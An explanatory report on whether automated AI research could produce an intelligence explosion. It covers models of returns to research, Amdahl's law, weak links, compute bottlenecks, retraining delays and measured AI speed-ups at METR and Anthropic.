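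If improvements reached the AI researchers only every three months in the fastest case, with r at 2, the researchers would work through each three-month round at the pace set by the software they had at its start.

| Time from handover | Improvements help at once | Improvements help every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 5.8 times | 3.5 times |
| 18 months | 68 times | 9 times |
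| 24 months | Already infinite | 37 times |
| 30 months | Already infinite | 412 times |

Progress still accelerates with the delay, and efficiency quadruples in the final three months. But efficiency never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The doubling time shrinks in both columns, so a shrinking doubling time is evidence that progress is accelerating, but not that efficiency will become infinite.

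Ord proves that the value becomes infinite if and only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and the gains add up without limit. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that all the rounds together take four years. The rounds have to shorten fast enough for this to happen. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on add up to more than any number of years, so they wouldn't produce an infinite value however large the gains in each round. If the rounds do shorten fast enough, the gains don't need to grow from one round to the next.

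Eth and Davidson also considered shorter training runs. If software becomes 30 times as efficient to train, a company could make its runs a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 10 percent less time than the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 25 percent less time, they will fit into 8 months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

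Ord doubts that rounds can keep getting shorter. An agent can already rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Better training methods take months, and a new technology for printing chips can take decades. He expects each loop to have some minimum time.

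This doesn't rule out progress that most people would call explosive. If rounds shortened to a week but no further, and each improved the software by 10 percent, efficiency would still rise about 140-fold in a year. Eth and Davidson don't expect training times to reach zero either, so the disagreement is mostly about how much software will have improved by the time rounds stop getting shorter.

Ord finds it plausible that progress would start out exponential, at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over and shortens the rounds. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth would be exponential again but much faster, and it would eventually level off near some limit. On a logarithmic chart, the period of acceleration appears as a bend between two straight lines. The bend looks more abrupt if the rounds get shorter quickly.

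We can't tell from early measurements which path AI is on. Suppose some measure of AI grew 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. This wouldn't show that the curve was heading for infinity, because if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 points, the measure would still be finite at every future date. A measured r above 1 is evidence of acceleration over the period measured, but r may change later. Ord therefore also wants AI companies to track how long their rounds take, and suggests that governments could require them to report it.

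### More copies or smarter ones?

Ord also objects that the usual model leaves out gains in intelligence. When A doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, each no smarter than before. He calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower limit, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

Ho and Whitfill share this concern and say that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little. Eth and Davidson avoid the problem by counting a new ability as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. This makes the equation consistent, but someone still has to measure how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth.

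The answer could move r in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case smarter models would speed up research more than the equation allows. But Ho and Whitfill think intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would mean less progress for the same research effort. In addition, most estimates for AI measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of copies depends on how efficiently they can run it. In OpenAI's study of image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15, but the study covers only one field.

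The choice of measure also affects whether progress seems to accelerate. Chess programs have improved fairly steadily in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so fairly steady gains in Elo mean roughly exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a given opponent. Ord sees no clear reason to call either measure the natural one.

Some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a machine stops making mistakes, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only risen to 100 percent. Ord thinks the time horizon behaves similarly. A system with an infinite time horizon could complete tasks of any length, as long as they were the kind in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might do the same work with far less computing power.

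## Could steady automation still end in an abrupt rise?

Jones's equation, with AI supplying the labour, starts when AI does all of the research. Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, describes a gradual handover before then, much like the one Christiano expected. It leaves open how much of the acceleration would come before AI takes over the last human task and how much after. Simple arithmetic suggests that much of the acceleration could come right at the end, even if the handover is steady.

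### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives how much faster a whole process runs when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 50 days' worth of the work in almost no time. The project now takes about 50 days, so research runs twice as fast. If AI does 90 days' worth, about ten days remain and research runs ten times as fast. In general, if AI does a share s of the work in almost no time, research runs about 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

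In the table, AI takes over another ten percentage points of the original work every year.

| Years from the start | Share AI does | Research speed if AI takes almost no time | Research speed if AI works 10 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 20 | 6.9 |
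| 9.9 | 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 100% | No limit | 10 |

In the third column, the first nine years produce as much research as 23 years at the old speed. The next eleven months produce another 23 years' worth. Automation advances at the same pace throughout, but each ten points removes a larger fraction of the work that people still do. Going from 0 to 10 percent removes a tenth of it, going from 80 to 90 percent removes half, and the last ten points remove all that remains.

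The final column shows how much this depends on AI taking almost no time. If AI does each task ten times as fast as a person, research can run at most ten times as fast, and its speed less than doubles in the final year.

### When the hardest tasks come last

A steady ten points a year is a strong assumption, because people usually automate the easy tasks first. If AI instead takes over a fifth of the remaining human work each year, it does 20 percent of the original work after one year, 36 percent after two, and 89 percent after ten. Research speed then rises by 25 percent every year, with no surge at the end. If the remaining tasks get harder, so that AI takes over a smaller fraction of them each year, the yearly percentage gain in speed shrinks.

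Researchers also move their time to whatever AI can't do. Amdahl's law already includes the benefit of this. When AI does 90 percent of the work, all ten members of a team can work on tasks that used to occupy one of them. After that, making AI better at the tasks it already does barely speeds up research. The shift also makes it easy to overestimate how much has been automated. If AI takes over half of what the staff do this year and half of what they still do next year, it has taken over 75 percent of the original work, not all of it.

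*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Automation slowed in percentage points, but the share of remaining human tasks automated each year stayed nearly steady, between 1.6 and 1.9 percent, which is the pattern that produces no surge.

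Jones and Tonetti got these figures by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each was in a given year, a measurement they call heroic. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust. The slowdown is still believable, because what remained by 2023 was largely work that had proved hard to automate for seventy years.

They also calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Under their most cautious assumption about how tasks combine, the figure was 57 percent. Better machines raised productivity mainly because people kept finding new tasks for them.

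### How weak are the weak links?

Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". How much they slow research depends on whether more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. For example, a lab with few good ideas might compensate by testing many mediocre ones. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how well this works. If σ is 0, it doesn't work at all. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output on some tasks would make research unlimited too. If σ is between 0 and 1, research speed has a ceiling, however good AI becomes at the tasks it can do.

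Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates this ceiling for a lab that can move its budget between tasks. If AI is infinitely good at a share s of the work, research can run at most (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)) times as fast, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share AI does | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
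|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 10 | 25 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 for the whole economy, and Benjamin Jones mostly uses 0.5 for research. The difference matters little when AI does half the work, but it has an enormous effect when AI does nearly all of it. Predicting the last stage of automation therefore requires knowing σ quite precisely.

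Benjamin Jones starts from a typical lab, which spends about two thirds of its budget on staff and one third on equipment, buildings and materials. If AI became infinitely good at everything the equipment does but took over none of the staff's work, progress would speed up at most 2.25-fold. The limit would be 4-fold if AI also took over a quarter of the staff's tasks, and 225-fold if it took over 90 percent. In the last case, the work left to people originally took one fifteenth of the budget (a tenth of two thirds), and the limit is 15 squared.

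In this model, AI cannot produce a tenfold speed-up until it has taken over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. If it has taken over 60 percent, machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now to reach that speed-up, compared with only about 10 times at 80 percent. Near the threshold, a modest increase in the share of tasks automated can therefore replace a huge increase in ability.

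The value of 0.5 has some support. Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which the median was about 0.5, but that study looked at differences between human researchers, not between people and machines. He adds that a computer can do a matrix calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, hasn't sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones (2026) uses the same example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and points out that people still have to decide which matrix to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

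Benjamin Jones, however, expects very large gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and modest ones where experiments make up much of the work, as in drug development. AI research has a lot in common with both. All these multiples also describe only the initial rise in speed, which fades if ideas get harder to find.

### A slow explosion

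Jones and Tonetti also simulate a feedback loop for the whole economy, in which automation produces more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to just 2.5 percent by 2075. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth starts at 4.2 percent and passes 6 percent in 2030 and 9 percent by 2040. In that case, growth becomes infinite only once the last weak links are gone, around 2060, and it never does if some essential tasks always need a person.

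In the slower scenario, Jones and Tonetti also compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep 3 percent of the tasks. Growth explodes in the first and ends up at about half a percent a year in the second, but the two curves are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. Data from the early and middle stages of automation may therefore contain almost no information about how it ends.

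*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Charles Jones's approach but forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come earlier. The fastest scenario in the version of the Jones and Tonetti paper it discusses reaches 13 percent by then.

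The choice of σ applies to AI research better than the dates do. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night and running a kindergarten class, and AI research has no tasks like these. Its weak links are more likely to be judgement about what to try next or the chips needed to run experiments.

### Capability and efficiency

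In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies the idea of weak links to AI research. Like Chan and colleagues, Tadepalli doubts that enough mediocre researchers can always replace one excellent one, and therefore splits AI progress into two parts. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks.

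If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips still run the same number of AI workers. A thousand workers can put 100 on each of ten tasks, but only ten on each of a hundred. Automating more tasks still helps for a while, but it can't keep progress accelerating because the AI workforce doesn't grow.

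Both must therefore improve fast enough for a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Tadepalli gives each its own r, the returns to research effort. Both values must be above 1, and the lower one determines how progress behaves in the long run.

Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

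Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

1. METR timed skilled people on 96 of its test tasks. From the spread of those times, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that it couldn't do before.
2. About 46 percent of the growth in the horizon comes from better software and the rest from more computing power. Only the software part counts towards a software intelligence explosion. On its own, it shrinks the human share of the work by about 69 percent a year.
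3. Because the tasks depend on one another, each reduction in the human share raises the ceiling on research speed by a larger factor. With σ at 0.61, this gives an r of 3.45.

These steps assume that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and that AI keeps taking over the same fraction of the remaining work even when little is left. METR assembled its tasks to test AI systems, not to represent how researchers spend their time. Choosing a research direction may be hard for reasons that have little to do with its length. If AI still can't do a few tasks like that, capability could become the constraint after all.

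To allow for errors in the inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. Both versions of r were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. Only the efficiency r fell short of 1 in 37 percent, only the capability r in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Efficiency had the lower r in 80 percent of the simulations, so it is the more likely constraint.

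Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. Even an "explosion" in this sense may not be abrupt. With r at 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate by only about 5 percent in the long run. Over a few years, that acceleration would be hard to tell from ordinary exponential growth.

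Most of the reducible uncertainty comes from the speed of efficiency gains. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did. The four published estimates that Tadepalli combines range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without individual improvements. They accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes, such as the transformer, that help more in larger training runs.

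Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI workers and leaves out the chips that those workers would need for their experiments.

### What holds research back once people don't?

Suppose a 100-day project consists of 80 days of people's work and 20 days of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does half of the people's work in no time, research runs 1.7 times as fast. At 90 percent it runs 3.6 times as fast, and at 100 percent it reaches its limit of 5 times, because the 20 days of waiting remain. The surge at the end of the earlier table therefore disappears.

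That assumes the 20 days can't shrink, but Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power. Whether the limit holds depends on how far thinking can replace computing power.

Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for less of the other, as with buses and trains. They are *complements* if each is of little use without the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels. Here σ is now measured between research labour and computing power, which are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements and the number of chips is fixed, even infinitely many AI researchers couldn't push progress past a certain speed.

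Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, yet its share of companies' research budgets rose. If the two were complements, companies would have needed them in fairly fixed proportions, and computing's share would have fallen. Whitfill and Wu put σ at 2.58, which would make labour and computing power strong substitutes. At that value, when computing power halves in price relative to staff, companies use about six times as much of it per researcher.

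The result reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so each large experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. Companies still didn't replace the experiments with more people. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would make large experiments and researchers almost perfect complements.

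The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion. If labour and computing power are substitutes, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, but if they are complements, it keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to start an explosion.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct data on computing power used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just within the range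 for complements, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

One technical reason to lean towards complements is that taking account of the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the simpler version of the equation were right. But both versions could be wrong.

### Can good ideas replace chips?

Davidson had argued a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited a σ of 0.7 for labour and equipment in American factories. If the same value held for AI research, and labour and chips counted equally, unlimited AI labour would make software progress at most about 6 times as fast as today.

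Davidson first replies that the ceiling is sensitive to σ. It is 32 times today's pace at a σ of 0.83 and about 1,000 times at 0.91. Economists typically estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changes by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would multiply AI labour by thousands or more. The factory figures also describe what happens when a company hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster.

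Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible because unlimited brilliant researchers could speed up every part of the software, design much better experiments and learn from smaller ones. Most of this has no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. These are judgements based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has measured the ceiling.

Slow adjustment may also explain some of the low estimates of σ. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff gets little extra output until it reorganises. Economists tend to find higher values over longer periods. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

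His best historical argument is that progress did not slow as large experiments became scarcer. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of experiments that anyone could run near that size fell sharply. If progress depended strictly on those experiments, it should have slowed. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which σ is zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because rapid growth in the number of researchers over the same years may have hidden some of the effect.

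Improvements that help mainly in large training runs make an abrupt rise less likely, because automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would gain less from them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers this argument suggestive but the evidence shaky, and adds that automated researchers might plausibly find a way around the problem.

Davidson thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the shortage of chips makes little difference until AI labour has grown to roughly 100,000 times the human contribution. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. He and Eth gave 30 to 60 percent to mere acceleration, which requires much less.

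The pace of AI research can rise abruptly even if a chip shortage later stops the rise. But if the pace can reach only 2 or 3 times today's, even fully automating research would appear as a fairly modest bend in the trend.

Better data could reduce the uncertainty. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* proposes, among other tests, giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. If teams with small budgets make nearly as much progress as the others, labour can replace a good deal of computing power.

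### Training each new model from scratch

Even with enough chips, AI researchers can't use all of their discoveries immediately. A new basic design, or a better method for the main training run, usually means training a new model from scratch. Until that run finishes, the old model has to keep doing the research.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively reaches the same conclusion as Eth and Davidson, that retraining would delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

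How much retraining delays an explosion depends on how long a training run takes when the explosion begins. In the spreadsheet model in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long if the initial run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion takes more than ten months in the 100-day case and more than seven months in the 30-day case, whereas without retraining it could take three or four months.

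A simpler theoretical calculation in the same note gives a smaller delay because it assumes that developers have already been shortening their runs before the explosion starts. It is uncertain whether they would. So far, when companies have needed less computing power for a given result, they have had good reason to use the savings to train a larger model instead of shortening the run. If they keep doing that until AI takes over the research, the longer delays are more realistic, and a rise that might have taken one season would take most of a year.

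## How much of researchers' extra output reaches AI progress?

How soon AI research runs into these limits depends partly on how much faster AI already makes researchers. METR has tested this in controlled trials, and Anthropic has published figures about its own staff. The results range from a slowdown to a 52-fold gain, largely because they measure different things.

### Trials with and without AI

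METR (2026) compares two trials with experienced software developers. In one, run between February and June 2025, developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

Random assignment prevented the developers from saving the most suitable tasks for AI, so this is stronger evidence than a survey. But it covers only one kind of programmer, using early-2025 models.

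In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten developers returned, 47 new ones joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. The last column of the table shows each result as a researcher speed-up, where a value below 1 is a slowdown.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
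| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI having no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers kept the tasks where AI would help most out of the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

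Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and doesn't help with the others, so the list takes 68 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of about 1.5x. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no speed-up.

Agents also made it hard to tell how many hours a task had taken, because developers could leave an agent working on one task while they did something else. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up, but that this type of trial can no longer reliably measure the speedup.

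METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for further training an existing model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to achieve what others did in eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

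The pilot used one task with an easily measured goal, which much research lacks. It also compared two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. But if one year's models can differ this much, the trials from 2025 are weak evidence about researchers in late 2026.

### Eight times as much code

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports the eightfold rise in merged code. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025.

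Kwa (2026) reports that output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The biggest rise came in the first quarter of 2026, which he associates with Mythos Preview.

AI progress is only loosely related to how much code each engineer produces. Anthropic's models improved enormously between 2021 and 2024, even though the average engineer merged no more code over that period. The company was also growing and training on more chips.

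Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But if nobody would have spent that long on those errors, Anthropic gained the value of having fewer errors rather than four years of research.

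To avoid counting lines of code, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On a small but growing share of the days people contributed, a contributor's changes came to more than 24 hours of work by this measure. If the estimates are accurate, this method corrects for padded code, but a change that takes days to reproduce may still be of little use.

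In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude cases like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The 2025 trial is a reason to agree. Developers in that trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4, and correcting for the same error would reduce a speed-up of 4 to about 2.8. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff, who have far more practice with AI, make the same error. METR also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, about Opus 4.6, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

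In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing the share of its AI research and development that AI performs. Campbell (2026) reports the first figure, 26 percent, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If that 26 percent took people no time and the rest took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. But people may still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, and Claude helps with much of the rest, so the share can't be converted directly into a speed-up.

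### Large gains on small parts

Anthropic's most dramatic number comes from a test it gives every new model. Claude must speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without breaking the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

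Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that real training runs won't speed up nearly as much. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other or with a person.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose many versions of a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important matrix multiplication routine used to train its Gemini models by 23 percent, even though experts had already tuned the code. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, or about one day in a three-month run.

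The two percentages imply that the routine took up about 5 percent of training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter. Many such savings could add up, but each has to come from a different part of the process.

A gain can also disappear when researchers try to use it at full scale. In April 2026 Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

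Choosing what to try next is one of the tasks that AI has sped up least. To test how well Claude models do this, Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice and asked the models what they would have done. Another Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged the answers. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. So the models may be good at helping a researcher who is stuck, but not yet able to replace a good one.

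Faster coding has moved the bottleneck to code review. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to one hour, the change takes three hours instead of ten. Engineers then finish 3.3 times as many changes, but spend two thirds of their time reviewing. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck there, as Amdahl's law would predict, and it now has Claude check every change too. A test on old code found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

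Experiments are harder to speed up. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers what would limit progress if they had abundant AI labour. Most named the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour wouldn't speed things up enormously.

### From code to researchers

Kwa tries to work out how much faster researchers must be working if they produce eight times as much code. He divides research into coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and starts with a standard formula from economics:

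research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median answer when he asked people. If code output rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with anything else, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

In this formula, researchers keep spending half their time coding. In practice they might code less, because they already have all the code they need, or more, because coding has become so productive. Kwa therefore varies the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

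| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The speed-up hardly changes because two effects offset each other. When σ is low, researchers have little use for extra code, so they would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast. That frees nearly all their coding time for other work. When σ is high, they spend almost the whole day coding, and a much smaller gain in coding speed is enough to produce eight times as much. (The close agreement is partly luck. It is tightest when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, and 8 happens to be near that.)

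AI probably speeds up less important code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, and he settles on about 2.5. This covers only help with coding. If AI also made researchers' other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.83.

The main weakness of this estimate is the eightfold figure, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83, a rough central value, gives 4.4 and lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code inflates the figure much more than this, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output has more than tripled since.

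Researchers may also write code because it has become easy or fun, even when it barely helps. Kwa mentions colleagues who redid a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Anthropic also sells software, so some of its new code improves products but not the next model.

Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion, and modest corrections would overturn it. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the researcher speed-up to about 1.6. The code count therefore makes a speed-up of 8 very unlikely, but doesn't show whether the true speed-up is above 2.

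Kwa estimates the effect on overall progress with a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the researcher speed-up to the power of 0.55 because research also needs chips. Under this rule, a researcher speed-up of 2.83 makes AI research as a whole 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its pace takes a speed-up of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a lasting doubling, even though its staff reported a speed-up of 4.

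### From progress back to researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons backward from METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before, and asks how much faster its researchers must be working to cause that. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.

1. Capabilities depend on effective compute, which grows through both better software and more chips. Suppose effective compute used to double three times a year, and software provided half of that growth. To reach six doublings while chips still provide 1.5, software must provide 4.5, three times as many as before. If software used to provide two thirds of the growth, it must go from two doublings to five, or 2.5 times as many. Cotra's estimate is that software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
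2. Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that only the work has sped up. Making software progress 3 times as fast then requires researchers to work 3², or 9, times as fast. Because she is unsure how much progress has sped up and how much of that is due to AI, she widens the range for software to 2 to 3 times, which gives 4 to 9 times for researchers.
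3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. If the next improvements need 10 percent more research input and computing power grows no faster than before, researchers have to work another 21 percent faster, because 1.1² is 1.21. A speed-up of 9 would have to become 11 just to maintain the pace. Progress had already been fast for several months, so Cotra guesses that researchers now need a speed-up of about 10.

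A tenfold speed-up is a much larger gain than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate work and get in one another's way. Cotra compares it to giving each person ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect no matter how many people it hired.

Anthropic staff have informally reported that the company's internal models speed them up about 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. The match is only weak support for her estimate, because people have misjudged their own speed before and the estimate is very uncertain.

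Every step depends on an assumption that may be wrong. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out the correction for harder ideas.

| Assumption | Software progress must be faster by | Researchers must be faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Software gave half to two thirds of earlier growth; work and experiments matter equally | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| Software gave all of the earlier growth | 2 times | 4 times |
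| Software gave only a third of it | 4 times | 16 times |
| AI explains only a 1.7-fold rise in progress | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6 times |
| Researchers' work counts for a third and experiments for two thirds | 2.5 to 3 times | 16 to 27 times |
| Work can easily replace experiments (σ = 2) | 2.5 to 3 times | 5 to 6 times |
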